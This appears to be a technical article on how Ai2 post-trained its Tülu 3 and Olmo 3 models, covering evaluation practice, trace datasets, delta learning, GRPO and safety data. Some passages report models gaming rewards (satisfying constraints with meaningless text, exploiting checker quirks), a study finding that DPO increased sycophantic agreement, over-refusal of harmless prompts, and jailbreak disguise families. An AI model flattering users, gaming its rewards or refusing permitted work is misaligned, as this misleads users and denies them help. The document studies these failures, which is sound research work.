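|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think 32B after SFT | 83.9 | 37.0 | 69.1 |
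| After DPO | 80.6 | 34.4 | 78.6 |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B, final | 89.0 | 47.6 | 74.2 |
| Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | 93.8 | 68.1 | 69.1 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 86.5 | 37.3 | 75.6 |

The IFEval score of 93.8 comes from training on IFEval's own templates. The 68.1 on IFBench is more impressive because its test templates were not in the training set. But the same researchers wrote both sets and aimed both at skills such as counting, copying and formatting, so the score is weaker evidence about other kinds of constraints. In smaller runs, Ettinger and colleagues found that training on IFEval constraints alone lowered AlpacaEval scores, and that mixing in chat prompts scored by a language model prevented this. AlpacaEval still fell by five points between Olmo 3 and Olmo 3.1.

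IFEval and IFBench cover only constraints that a program can check and that apply to the whole answer. *LIFT* (2026) adds constraints on content and on single parts of an answer. It also comes with a training set, so future scores on it, too, may partly reflect practice.

### Training on the test task

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, named this kind of practice "training on the test task", which covers any use of knowledge about a test during training. They don't consider it cheating, unlike training on the test questions, and they accept that it may be unavoidable. Their definition includes choosing pretraining data by its effect on benchmark scores. By the same reasoning, much of the work on Tülu 3's data mixes would count.

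Some developers use tests more directly, to select the training data itself. *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* picked SFT examples by their similarity to sample test questions, and *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) did the same for pretraining data. The second paper trained a small classifier to recognise documents that resemble benchmark examples, and by default kept only the best-matching 10% of tokens.

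Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues argue that training on data resembling a test distorts comparisons between models. They tested 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. For the same amount of pretraining computation, models trained after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than earlier ones. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same practice data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K. Both leads shrank to half a point, too small to distinguish from zero, which means the older models had scored lower because they had less practice, not because developers had since learned to train better models.

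Leaked questions are unlikely to explain the newer models' lead on MMLU. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, the newer models had no lead in the usual format, in which the evaluator compares the probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. They had a large lead when the researchers listed the options and asked the model to pick one, as MMLU does. The questions were the same in both formats, so the newer models must have been better at the multiple-choice format.

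*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) proposes giving every model the same practice before a test. The paper tried this on 61 models and 24 benchmarks, fine-tuning each model separately for each benchmark. Average agreement between pairs of benchmarks, measured by Kendall's tau (1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones), rose from 0.52 to 0.76. This means that two benchmarks agreed on which of two models was better about 76% of the time before the equal practice and about 88% of the time after it.

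The method needs suitable practice data, and its results depend on the data chosen. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports that the same base model can score quite differently after training on different reasoning datasets, which makes comparisons on reasoning tasks unstable. Even MMLU's official training questions are a poor match for its test, because they focus on reading comprehension while the test covers general knowledge. The paper proposes a form of reinforcement learning at test time that needs no training set.

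A more basic reply is that targeted practice can teach a real skill. The Tülu 3 team argue that a model trained on data built for representative tests of a skill will also do well on other tests of that skill. Their maths data and the IFBench results support this, but their persona instructions are a counterexample. Giving every model the same practice before testing would also hide much of what a post-training recipe contributes. Someone who wants a model to keep to a word limit today isn't helped by knowing that another model could have learned to do so. Zhang and colleagues agree that testing a model as it stands is still useful for judging whether it is ready to deploy.

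The right kind of test therefore depends on the decision. Olmo 3.1's 31-point lead over Qwen 3 on IFBench matters to a user who needs a model to follow such constraints. But it is poor evidence that Ai2 has the better base model or training method, because Alibaba might close much of the gap by training on the same public constraints. For someone choosing a base model to train further, it is fairer to compare models after equal practice.

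### When a difference means something

Even a well-chosen test gives slightly different scores each time it is run, because the model picks its words partly at random. Ettinger and colleagues measured this by running each test three times on each of 14 models. The average standard deviation was 1.48 points for GPQA, 1.24 for AlpacaEval and 0.88 for IFEval, but only 0.22 for MMLU. Test size explains some of the difference, since GPQA has a few hundred questions and MMLU about 14,000. The Olmo 3 paper lists Olmo 3.1 Think 32B's GPQA score as 57.5 in one table and 56.7 in another, a 0.8-point gap that is well within the normal variation between runs.

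These figures are useful for interpreting the team's data experiments. The team started with a base mix of 100,000 examples with thinking traces, then added at most 100,000 examples from one other source at a time. The table shows two of the additions. SYNTHETIC-2 is a public collection of problems with verified answers.

| SFT data | GPQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Base mix | 31.0 | 52.4 |
| Base mix and persona instructions | 31.3 | 64.1 |
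| Base mix and SYNTHETIC-2 | 35.5 | 66.5 |

SYNTHETIC-2 beat the persona instructions by 4.2 points on GPQA and 2.4 on MMLU. Both scores in a comparison are noisy, so the standard deviation of their difference is √2 times that of a single score, or about 2.1 points for GPQA and 0.31 for MMLU. A common rule of thumb is to take a difference seriously if it exceeds two standard deviations. The GPQA gap is right around that threshold, while the MMLU gap is more than seven standard deviations, which makes it much stronger evidence even though it is smaller in points. The 0.3 points that the persona instructions added to the base mix's GPQA score are too few to distinguish from noise.

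Two standard deviations is a lenient standard here because the team compared seven altered mixes with the base mix on nine tests. Of those 63 comparisons, about three would pass by luck even if none of the changes had any effect. The noise figures also come from repeated tests of a finished model, so they leave out the variation added by training again with a different random seed, which the 70B Tülu 3 runs showed.

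Running each test three times and averaging the scores would cut the noise by about 40% but triple the computing needed. Testing already takes a lot of computing for models that reason at length. Ettinger and colleagues allowed up to 32,768 tokens per answer and had each model attempt every AIME problem 32 times. Testing took 10 to 20% of their computing budget while they were developing the 7B recipe.

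## Reasoning data and the Olmo 3 recipe, 2025

The Tülu 3 models answered directly or after brief working. In 2025 open groups began to train models that first write a long thinking trace, in which they may try an approach, check the result, find a mistake and start again. DeepSeek had shown that small models could learn to do this through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) alone, using traces from a larger reasoning model. The small models scored well on hard maths and science questions.

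Training on long traces takes a lot of compute. Ai2's SFT sets for Olmo 3 Think and Olmo 3 Instruct have about the same number of examples, but Instruct answers without a trace. Ettinger and colleagues list 45.4 billion training tokens for Think and 3.4 billion for Instruct. Traces also have to come from a teacher model that shows its reasoning, and few strong models did. Two that did, DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B, generated most of the traces that Ai2 used.

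### The open trace datasets

Ai2 started from data that other groups had published. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) studied data recipes for reasoning models in *OpenThoughts*. Their dataset, OpenThoughts3, has 1.2 million examples in maths, code and science. QwQ-32B generated the reasoning traces, including 16 different ones for each maths problem.

SYNTHETIC-2 came from Prime Intellect, a company that runs AI workloads on computers contributed from many places. Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-2 Release* (2025) announced four million verified traces and reported that more than 1,250 GPUs had joined in three days. According to Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-2*, an updated DeepSeek-R1 wrote the traces, and other models attempted the checkable tasks to measure their difficulty. To keep the data varied, the project also included tasks that no program could check, such as questions from public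 forums. Ai2 took only examples with verified answers.

NVIDIA released several post-training datasets under the Nemotron name. For the coding part of one dataset, it used DeepSeek-R1 to write 32 to 40 answers to each question. NVIDIA kept the answers that had a complete reasoning trace followed by code, and checked that the code was syntactically valid. This check is weak because valid code can still compute the wrong thing.

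### Building the SFT set

Ai2 named its post-training data for Olmo 3 "Dolci". The SFT set for the 7B thinking model, Dolci Think SFT, has 2,268,468 examples.

| Skill | Main sources | Examples | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths and science | OpenThoughts3, SYNTHETIC-2 | 956,835 | 42% |
| Coding | Python problems collected by Ai2, Nemotron, OpenThoughts3 | 669,354 | 30% |
| Chat and precise instructions | Persona instructions, other instructions with constraints, WildChat | 448,769 | 20% |
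| Many languages | Aya | 98,597 | 4% |
| Safety | WildJailbreak, WildGuardMix, CoCoNot | 89,642 | 4% |
| Other | TableGPT, questions about Olmo itself | 5,271 | under 1% |

Many of the prompts were already in Tülu 3, but their answers had no reasoning traces, so Ai2 generated new answers. DeepSeek-R1 answered the chat, safety and multilingual prompts, and QwQ-32B answered most of the rest. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), an outside study of 13 Olmo 3 checkpoints, contrasts this reliance on two teachers with the wider range of sources behind the Instruct data.

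Some OpenThoughts3 traces were cut off before the answer because QwQ-32B, which generated them, was limited to 16,000 tokens. A model trained on such traces learns to reason without reaching an answer. Ai2 ran the prompts for those traces through QwQ-32B again with twice the limit and discarded any traces that were still incomplete.

Ai2 checked answers differently depending on the subject. For its own Python problems, it collected up to 16 answers per prompt from QwQ-32B, ran them against tests written by GPT-4.1 and kept those that passed. For instructions with constraints, it used a program to check whether the answers met each constraint. Filtering reduced one set of these from 286,003 examples to 135,851. The other filters listed for that set removed less than 2%, so most of the loss probably came from answers that broke a constraint.

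Ai2 then removed examples with unclear or non-commercial licences, along with answers that mentioned other model developers or gave a knowledge cutoff date. It also deleted traces that repeated themselves, such as by using the same sentence ten or more times. About 0.1% of QwQ-32B's answers had this fault, including some whose final answer was right.

Most filters removed 1% of a dataset or less. One exception removed 48% of the newly added WildChat examples, using the dataset's own labels for unsafe conversations. Another deleted answers in which at least 5% of the characters were Chinese, to keep Olmo's reasoning in English. This removed 5.6% of the multilingual Aya set, presumably including some good answers to Chinese questions. The team also cut back on bare greetings and on requests that a text model can't fulfil, such as generating an image. They report that this improved the model's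 behaviour in informal trials but give no score.

### Testing each source on a small mix

The team tested which sources helped by comparing a base mix of 100,000 examples from OpenThoughts3 with versions that added one other source or replaced the mix's code examples with different ones. They trained a checkpoint of Olmo 2, Ai2's previous model family, for these comparisons.

| SFT data | Average of 9 tests | MATH | HumanEval+ | AlpacaEval | IFEval |
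|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base mix | 39.2 | 74.6 | 35.4 | 19.0 | 35.7 |
| With SYNTHETIC-2 | 47.3 | 82.0 | 39.6 | 26.9 | 53.4 |
| With persona instructions | 45.9 | 74.5 | 25.0 | 34.2 | 70.4 |
| With WildChat and Open Assistant | 44.2 | 74.0 | 28.7 | 38.5 | 48.8 |
| With safety data | 40.9 | 74.2 | 31.7 | 33.0 | 40.9 |
| Code swapped for Ai2's Python problems | 36.9 | 72.1 | 30.5 | 18.1 | 29.4 |
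| Code swapped for Nemotron code | 34.5 | 74.4 | 22.6 | 16.6 | 26.6 |

Every addition raised the average, but the altered mixes were up to twice as large as the base mix, so some of the gain may come from their size. SYNTHETIC-2 was the only addition that didn't lower the HumanEval+ score. The persona instructions lowered that score by more than ten points but nearly doubled the IFEval score.

Both code swaps lowered the average and even the score on HumanEval+, a programming test. Ai2's own Python problems raised the score on MBPP, another programming test, from 34.7 to 37.8. Nemotron's code lowered eight of the nine scores and raised only GPQA, by two points, about what noise could produce.

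Ai2 still put 113,777 Nemotron code examples in the final set. Ettinger and colleagues say that they generally found each dataset helpful on at least one test, so they kept at least part of every one. With nine tests, that is an easy standard to meet. A source that does badly as a replacement in a small mix might still be useful as part of a much larger one, but the team didn't report an experiment with the full set to test this.

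The team trained on the full set for two passes, tried several learning rates and merged two of the resulting models by averaging their weights. They also used the Think SFT model as the starting point for Olmo 3 Instruct. In a trial at 7B, this raised the Instruct model's average from 44.5 to 47.8 without making its answers noticeably longer, so some of what the model learned from the traces still helped after it stopped writing them.

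### Delta learning

The team had Qwen 3 32B, which scored well above their own 7B model, write traces and answers for a further set of prompts. Continuing SFT on these made the Olmo model worse on every test. The team then used the same answers as the chosen half of preference pairs, with the rejected half coming from Qwen 3 0.6B, which is about one fiftieth the size of the 32B model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) on these pairs improved the Olmo model. LiveCodeBench, in the table, is a set of competitive programming problems.

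| Model | Average of 10 tests | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 32B, source of chosen answers | 83.2 | 71.0 | 89.6 | 87.4 |
| Qwen 3 0.6B, source of rejected answers | 35.1 | 15.2 | 34.4 | 62.3 |
| Olmo 3 7B after SFT (development version) | 70.3 | 58.8 | 67.0 | 79.7 |
| More SFT on the chosen answers | 64.5 | 52.8 | 55.1 | 76.0 |
| DPO on the pairs | 72.9 | 66.3 | 72.6 | 75.2 |

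This method is called delta learning because the useful part of a pair is the difference (delta) in quality between its two answers. Suppose both Qwen models start a maths problem by restating the question and setting up the same equation. The large model then checks its result, while the small one makes a mistake and carries on. SFT on the large model's answer makes all of it more likely, including habits that are no better than Olmo's own. The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the chosen and rejected answers' log-ratios. Roughly, the parts the answers share cancel out, and Olmo learns to prefer checking its result over making the mistake and carrying on.

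The method doesn't need a strong model. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) applied it to the 8B Tülu 3 SFT model, using chosen answers from Qwen 2.5 3B, which is less than half its size. The resulting model scored 0.4 points higher on average than the official Tülu 3 DPO model, whose preference data relied on much stronger models. In another run, chosen answers from a 3B Llama model raised the GSM8K score by 5.5 points, although the Llama model itself scored lower than Tülu 3 on that benchmark.

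It is less clear why imitation hurt Olmo. Ettinger and colleagues suggest that the Qwen answers were weaker than the traces the model had already learned from, though Qwen 3 32B's own scores don't make that obvious. The prompts may also have mattered. They came mostly from the Instruct data, which includes a lot of ordinary chat and older language tasks, and further SFT on those could have pulled the model away from the long, hard problems in its first SFT set. The comparison does show that the model learned something useful from the pairs that it didn't learn from the chosen answers alone.

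Delta learning also suited the shortage of open reasoning models, because it needs only two models and no judge, whereas the UltraFeedback method needs a varied pool of models to answer each prompt. Lambert, a member of the Olmo 3 team, writes in the newsletter Interconnects that the team arrived at much the same method as Hugging Face used for SmolLM3, an earlier small model. He adds that many early open thinking models probably lost performance by skipping preference tuning. The team filtered the chosen answers but not the rejected ones, since a bad rejected answer can still provide a useful contrast. The final Think set has 200,000 pairs, of which the 7B model used 150,000.

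### Pairs for the Instruct model

The team trained Olmo 3 Instruct on both kinds of pair. They first updated the Tülu 3 method with a newer judge, GPT-4.1, and better models to write the answers. This brought no improvement over Olmo 2's preference data, probably because nearly all the answers were now good, so the chosen and rejected ones hardly differed. The team therefore made the rejected answers worse by ensuring that two of the four answers to each prompt came from weak models, and by always rejecting the lowest-rated answer instead of drawing one at random.

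| Preference data for the 7B Instruct model | Average of 9 tests | BigBench-Hard | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (after SFT) | 51.9 | 47.7 | 65.5 |
| Olmo 2's pairs | 55.5 | 55.6 | 71.3 |
| Newer judge and answer models | 55.4 | 51.2 | 72.2 |
| The same, with weak models always included | 56.3 | 50.4 | 71.6 |
| The same, with the worst answer rejected | 57.4 | 53.6 | 72.6 |
| Delta-learning pairs only | 57.6 | 49.5 | 79.1 |
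| Delta-learning and judged pairs together | 60.4 | 66.9 | 80.0 |

The combination did best, but more than two thirds of its lead over delta learning alone came from BigBench-Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. On the other eight tests, the average gain was about one point.

Choosing prompts by subject was harder than choosing answers. When the team filled half of a 100,000-pair mix with extra code prompts, the score on HumanEval+, a coding benchmark, fell from 68.5 to 51.7. Scores on AlpacaEval and ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, peaked at around 75,000 to 100,000 delta-learning pairs, while the AIME 2024 score was still rising at that point. The team treated the number of pairs as a setting to tune, like the learning rate.

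Large models also tend to write longer answers than small ones, so the pairs can teach a model to be wordy. For chat and multi-turn conversations, the team kept only pairs whose answers differed by at most 100 tokens. The shorter answers lowered maths scores after DPO, but the model was better after reinforcement learning. The team attributes this to the training cap of about 8,000 tokens on the 7B model's answers, because a concise model can do more within that limit.

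The model may also pick up other differences between strong and weak models. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) measured how often Olmo 3 7B went along with a user who was wrong. The rate more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through reinforcement learning. It was higher after training on delta-learning pairs alone than on judged pairs alone. None of the benchmarks in the table would have revealed this change.

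### Reinforcement learning with OlmoRL

For the last stage, Ai2 built OlmoRL, a training system based on group relative policy optimization (GRPO). In Tülu 3, a separate value model estimated how well an answer was likely to do. GRPO instead has the model answer each prompt several times and compares each answer with the group's average. The advantage of answer i, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it, is:

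Aᵢ = rᵢ − (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_G) / G

Here rᵢ is the answer's reward and G is the number of answers, which is eight for Olmo 3. Suppose three of eight answers to a maths problem are correct. The correct answers get a reward of 1 and the others get 0, so the average reward is 3/8 = 0.375. Each correct answer has an advantage of 1 − 0.375 = 0.625, and each wrong one has 0 − 0.375 = −0.375. Training makes the three correct answers more likely and the five wrong ones less likely.

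Standard GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. For this group, that would turn +0.625 into about +1.29. If only one answer in eight were correct, its advantage would rise from +0.875 to about +2.65. The division gives extra weight to prompts that are very hard or very easy, so Ai2 left it out.

The advantage applies to every token in an answer. For each token, training tries to increase:

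min( q × A, clip(q, 0.8, 1.272) × A )

q is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer, and "clip" keeps q between the two limits. If a token in a correct answer had a probability of 10%, the model gains nothing further by raising it above 12.7%. In a wrong answer, it gains nothing by lowering it below 8%. This stops a single batch of answers from changing the model too much. OlmoRL averages over all tokens in the batch, and its 32B version also corrects for small differences between the probabilities calculated by the software that writes answers and the software that trains on them.

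For Olmo 3, Ai2 removed the penalty for moving away from the starting model. In Tülu 3, a weak penalty had let the model satisfy constraints with meaningless text, but the Olmo 3 team report no such problem. They used broader training data and, for part of it, rewarded answers for general quality.

| Domain | Prompts for Olmo 3 Think | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | 30,186 | 1 if a program finds the answer equivalent to the reference answer, otherwise 0 |
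| Precise instructions | 30,186 | 1 if the answer meets every constraint, otherwise 0 |
| Coding | 23,110 | Based on tests; the team tried both the share passed and all-or-nothing |
| General chat | 21,387 | 0 to 1 from a language model, using a reference answer if there is one |

The chat rewards aren't strictly verifiable, because Qwen 3 32B acts as the judge. For several coding sources, GPT-4.1 rewrote the problem, then wrote both a solution and the tests. The team kept a problem if the solution passed more than 80% of its tests, and deleted the tests it failed. If GPT-4.1 misunderstood the problem in the same way when writing the solution and the tests, the tests would reward a wrong solution.

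The chat prompts needed some cleaning by hand. WildChat contains a lot of role-play, and one fictional character, Natsuki, appeared 1,284 times in an early set of 57,819 chat prompts. The team limited each character to ten appearances.

### Dropping prompts that are too easy

If all eight answers to a prompt are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from it. OlmoRL discards such groups and keeps drawing new prompts until the batch is full, which the team calls active sampling.

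For the 7B Think model, Ai2 also filtered the prompts before training. The DPO model attempted each prompt eight times, and the team dropped any it solved more than 62.5% of the time, meaning six or more times. A prompt solved six times would still provide some training signal, since its two wrong answers have an advantage of −0.75, but the model would probably soon get all eight right. The team had no time to repeat the filtering for the 32B model, so they reused the 7B model's filtered prompts and relied on active sampling.

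The filtering saves a lot of computing because generating answers is the slowest part of the process. The answers averaged more than 10,000 tokens, and each update of the 32B model used eight answers to each of 128 prompts. The team assigned 160 GPUs to generating answers and 64 to training, and the training GPUs still spent about three quarters of their time waiting.

Answers also vary greatly in length, and waiting for the longest one before starting the next batch could waste up to 54% of the computing. OlmoRL starts a new answer as soon as another finishes, and updates the model's weights while answers are still in progress. Together with other software improvements, these changes raised the speed in a benchmark from 881 to 2,949 tokens per second. A 7B run that had taken about 15 days took six on the newer system.

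### What each stage added

The team trained the 7B Olmo 3 Think model with each of the two later stages separately and with both together, to test whether it needed both. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) ran for 1,000 steps.

| Stages | Average of 10 tests | AIME 2025 | GPQA | LiveCodeBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 | 57.6 | 45.8 | 67.8 | 77.9 |
| SFT and DPO | 72.7 | 62.7 | 48.6 | 75.1 | 75.9 |
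| SFT and RLVR | 71.9 | 62.4 | 42.7 | 70.7 | 82.8 |
| SFT, DPO and RLVR | 74.1 | 64.2 | 50.2 | 73.4 | 82.3 |

DPO alone added 2.6 points and RLVR alone added 1.8. Together they added 4.0, nearly the sum, so they seem to improve partly different things. RLVR recovered the IFEval points that DPO had lost and added more, but it lost some of DPO's gain on LiveCodeBench.

Each result comes from a single run, so the size of these differences is uncertain. The full recipe beats SFT and RLVR without DPO by 2.2 points on average, and about a third of that lead comes from GPQA, the noisiest test in the set. The case for including DPO is still fairly good, because the full recipe was ahead on eight of the ten tests and nearly level on the other two.

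The DPO model was more likely than the SFT model to solve an AIME problem at least once in 32 attempts, which may help explain why DPO makes a better starting point for RLVR. RLVR can only reinforce a correct answer if the model sometimes produces one.

Mixing domains helped prevent the model from exploiting its rewards. Training on a single domain produced higher rewards in that domain than training on mixed data, but not better test scores. The extra reward may have come from learning the quirks of the checker.

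### The longer run and the gap to Qwen 3

After releasing Olmo 3 Think 32B, Ai2 continued its RLVR run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs and released the result in December 2025 as Olmo 3.1 Think 32B. At $2 per GPU-hour, the extra training would cost about $226,000.

The model made large gains on IFEval and IFBench. It also improved from 72.5 to 78.1 on AIME 2025, from 76.8 to 80.6 on AIME 2024 and from 76.0 to 80.1 on ZebraLogic. Ai2 also mentions stronger coding in its announcement, but the three coding scores in the Olmo 3 paper changed by 0.3 points or less. Performance was still rising when the team stopped training because of limited compute.

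The table compares the thinking models with Alibaba's Qwen 3 models of similar size. OMEGA is a set of hard maths problems.

| Test | Olmo 3 Think 7B | Qwen 3 8B | Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | Qwen 3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 64.6 | 67.8 | 78.1 | 70.9 |
| OMEGA | 45.0 | 43.4 | 53.4 | 47.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | 75.2 | 86.2 | 83.3 | 90.2 |
| ZebraLogic | 66.5 | 85.2 | 80.1 | 88.3 |
| MMLU | 77.8 | 85.4 | 86.4 | 88.8 |
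| GPQA | 46.2 | 57.7 | 57.5 | 67.3 |

Across the paper's 16 non-safety tests, the 7B model averages 66.9 and Qwen 3 8B averages 70.3. At the larger size, Olmo 3.1 leads Qwen by 75.9 to 75.1. That lead depends on IFBench, because Olmo was trained on constraints similar to those in the test. Without IFBench, Qwen leads by just over one point.

Ettinger and colleagues think the 7B model trails on knowledge mainly because Alibaba trained its smaller Qwen 3 models on the outputs of its largest one. Ai2 had no larger Olmo model whose outputs it could use for training. They also point out that Olmo 3 Think 32B trained on about a sixth as many tokens as Qwen 3 32B. Both explanations are plausible, but nobody outside Alibaba can test them properly without Qwen's training data. A lack of knowledge wouldn't explain the 19-point gap on ZebraLogic, whose puzzles depend on deduction.

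The recipe may also suit its own base model better than others. In *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), Ai2 applied Olmo 3's post-training data to a new base model that departs from the standard transformer design. After post-training, the new model kept its lead over Olmo 3 on knowledge tests but did worse on long reasoning tests such as AIME and OMEGA. The team expect adapting the data would help. They also found that early results changed with the software used to generate answers, so the data may not explain the whole shortfall.

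## Safety data, 2024 to 2026

The comparison of Olmo 3 with Qwen 3 left out safety, which Ai2 scores separately. Safety data trains a model to refuse harmful requests. A good safety set also includes many prompts the model should answer, because a model that refuses everything is useless.

### What a safety set has to contain

The simplest safety examples pair a direct harmful request, such as asking for help tracking an ex-partner's phone, with a refusal. Disguised requests, often called jailbreaks or adversarial prompts, hide the same request in a framing such as a story or a role for the model to play. A model trained only on direct requests may learn to react to their wording and miss the disguised ones.

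Training only on harmful requests causes over-refusal, where the model refuses harmless requests too. If every prompt containing the word "kill" in the training data ends in a refusal, the model may also refuse to explain how to kill a frozen program. A safety set therefore needs contrastive prompts, which look harmful but aren't, with ordinary helpful answers.

There are also requests that a model shouldn't simply go along with, although no one would be harmed. The Tülu 3 team list four types:

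- Incomplete requests lack something the model needs, such as the letter it is supposed to translate.
- Unsupported requests ask for something the model can't do, such as watching a video.
- Indeterminate requests have no answer that anyone could know or agree on.
- Humanizing requests treat the model as a person, for example by asking about its childhood.

A flat refusal is often the wrong response here too. For the missing letter, the model should ask the user to paste it in.

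### CoCoNot, WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak

Tülu 3's safety data came from three datasets that Ai2 researchers had helped to build earlier in 2024.

| Dataset | Contents | Prompts in Tülu 3's SFT mix |
|---|---|---|
| CoCoNot | The four types above, unsafe requests and contrastive prompts | 10,983 |
| WildGuardMix | Direct and disguised prompts, both harmful and harmless | 50,000 |
| WildJailbreak | Direct and disguised prompts, both harmful and harmless | 50,000 |

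CoCoNot starts from a list of request types, with prompts for each taken from existing datasets or generated by GPT models. WildGuardMix combines model-written prompts with messages from real users and examples written by annotators. WildJailbreak draws on disguises that people had tried in real chatbot conversations, which a language model then combined with new requests. It also includes harmless requests in similar disguises, so that models trained on the data don't learn to refuse every disguised request.

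Ai2 cut the two larger datasets to 50,000 prompts each, after removing prompts that overlapped with its safety tests. The Tülu 3 team report that contrastive prompts such as CoCoNot's helped prevent over-refusal.

### Measuring refusal and over-refusal

Tülu 3's safety score is the average of six tests. A separate model, WildGuard, classifies each answer as a refusal or not. The table shows how often the 8B model and Meta's model of the same size responded correctly (refusing harmful prompts and, in two tests, answering harmless ones), as a percentage.

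| Test | Prompts | Tülu 3 after SFT | After DPO | Final | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 321 harmful requests | 98.4 | 94.4 | 94.7 | 82.8 |
| XSTest | 200 harmful requests and 250 harmless ones that resemble them | 90.4 | 92.4 | 93.3 | 92.7 |
| WildGuardTest | 1,725 direct and disguised prompts | 99.2 | 98.9 | 98.5 | 86.2 |
| JailbreakTrigger | 400 prompts using 13 kinds of disguise | 95.8 | 87.0 | 85.5 | 78.8 |
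| Do-Anything-Now | 300 harmful requests in a well-known family of disguises | 88.3 | 69.7 | 62.0 | 45.0 |
| WildJailbreakTest | 2,000 harmful and 210 harmless prompts, all disguised | 86.7 | 81.1 | 78.8 | 65.6 |
| Average | | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 | 75.2 |

Only two of the six tests, XSTest and WildJailbreakTest, measure over-refusal, so the average favours models that refuse often. Ettinger and colleagues used the same six tests for Olmo 3. Under their scoring rules, a model that refused every request would score 100 on four tests, 44 on XSTest and 50 on WildJailbreakTest, for an average of about 82. That is higher than Llama's 75.2, although the model would be useless. A high safety average therefore means little without the scores on harmless prompts.

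WildGuardTest and WildJailbreakTest also come from the same projects as two of the training datasets, so Tülu 3 was trained on very similar prompts, which may partly explain its lead over Llama on those two tests. Safety was the only skill for which the Tülu 3 team had no unseen test, so they couldn't check whether their choices had overfitted to these six tests. The large lead on Do-Anything-Now, which comes from a different project, suggests that the training carried over to other ways of disguising harmful requests.

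### Safety and the other skills

The Tülu 3 team retrained the 8B SFT model without its three safety datasets, and the safety score fell from 93.1 to 74.7. The other 11 scores fell by about half a point on average, and none changed by more than 1.9 points. The team concluded that safety data is "generally orthogonal" to the rest of the mix, meaning that the two can be chosen more or less independently.

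The model without safety data still scored about as well as Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Some of its remaining caution probably came from the rest of the training data, since GPT-4 wrote the WildChat answers and would have refused some requests.

The experiment supports the claim in one direction, since removing safety data had little effect on other skills, but other training does affect safety. Removing WildChat raised the SFT model's safety score from 93.1 to 95.2. The later stages, DPO and RLVR, both lowered the score. The 70B model's score also fell, from 94.4 after SFT to 89.0 after DPO and 88.3 after RLVR. The 405B model lost 2.2 points in DPO and regained about half of them in RLVR.

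Do-Anything-Now, which contains only harmful requests, accounts for more than half of the fall in the average. The final 8B model failed to refuse 38% of those requests, compared with about 12% after SFT. Some of the remaining decline could be a correction of over-refusal, since the 8B model's XSTest score rose by 2.9 points over the two stages.

Ai2's design of the later data may explain this. The preference data included safety prompts, but GPT-4o did not rate responses for harmlessness, and a refusal can easily score badly on helpfulness. RLVR covered only maths and following constraints, so nothing in that stage rewarded a refusal.

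Adding safety data had inconsistent effects on test scores in Ai2's experiments for Olmo 3. In a small mix for the thinking model, it raised the average of nine tests from 39.2 to 40.9. In a small mix for the Instruct model, it lowered the average of eight tests from 29.0 to 27.0, the worst result of the eight additions tried. The Instruct model's score on HumanEval+, a coding test, fell from 23.2 to 14.0, but extra instruction-following data lowered it almost as much, to 14.6, so the safety content may not be the cause. The effect could be much smaller in a mix of two million examples.

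### Safety scores in Olmo 3

The table compares the 32B Olmo models with others tested by Ettinger and colleagues. The last two columns come from the two halves of WildJailbreakTest. K2-V2 is a fully open model with 70 billion parameters, and DeepSeek-R1 32B is a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs.

| Model | Average of six safety tests | Disguised harmful prompts refused | Disguised harmless prompts answered |
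|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think after SFT | 64.8 | 17.6% | 99.2% |
| Olmo 3 Think, first release | 68.8 | 25.6% | 99.7% |
| Olmo 3.1 Think | 83.6 | 71.7% | 92.3% |
| Olmo 3.1 Instruct after SFT | 92.1 | 83.5% | 86.9% |
| Olmo 3.1 Instruct after DPO | 88.9 | 51.5% | 99.6% |
| Olmo 3.1 Instruct, final | 89.5 | 60.5% | 98.8% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 69.0 | 12.6% | 100.0% |
| Qwen 3 VL 32B Think | 82.7 | 47.0% | 94.0% |
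| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 63.6 | 13.7% | 99.2% |
| K2-V2 Instruct | 88.5 | 99.6% | 5.7% |

K2-V2 has the highest average of the four outside models, but it refused about 94% of the harmless prompts in the last column. It scored much better on XSTest (87.9), so it seems to refuse any disguised prompt but handle plain questions fairly well.

Olmo 3 Think and Olmo 3 Instruct scored 27 points apart after SFT, although their safety prompts came from the same three datasets. The 32B Think model had about 86,000 of these prompts and Instruct about 110,000, too small a difference to explain the gap. The teacher model is a more likely cause. DeepSeek-R1 wrote Think's answers to the safety prompts, and Ai2's accuracy checks removed nothing from the safety datasets. If DeepSeek-R1 sometimes complied with a disguised harmful request, Think would have learned to do the same. The low scores of DeepSeek-R1 32B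 fit this explanation, but no experiment with a different teacher has confirmed it.

The longer reinforcement learning run that produced Olmo 3.1 Think raised its safety average by 14.8 points, one of the largest changes in the results. Ettinger and colleagues overlook this gain when they describe most scores outside maths, reasoning and instruction following as largely unchanged.

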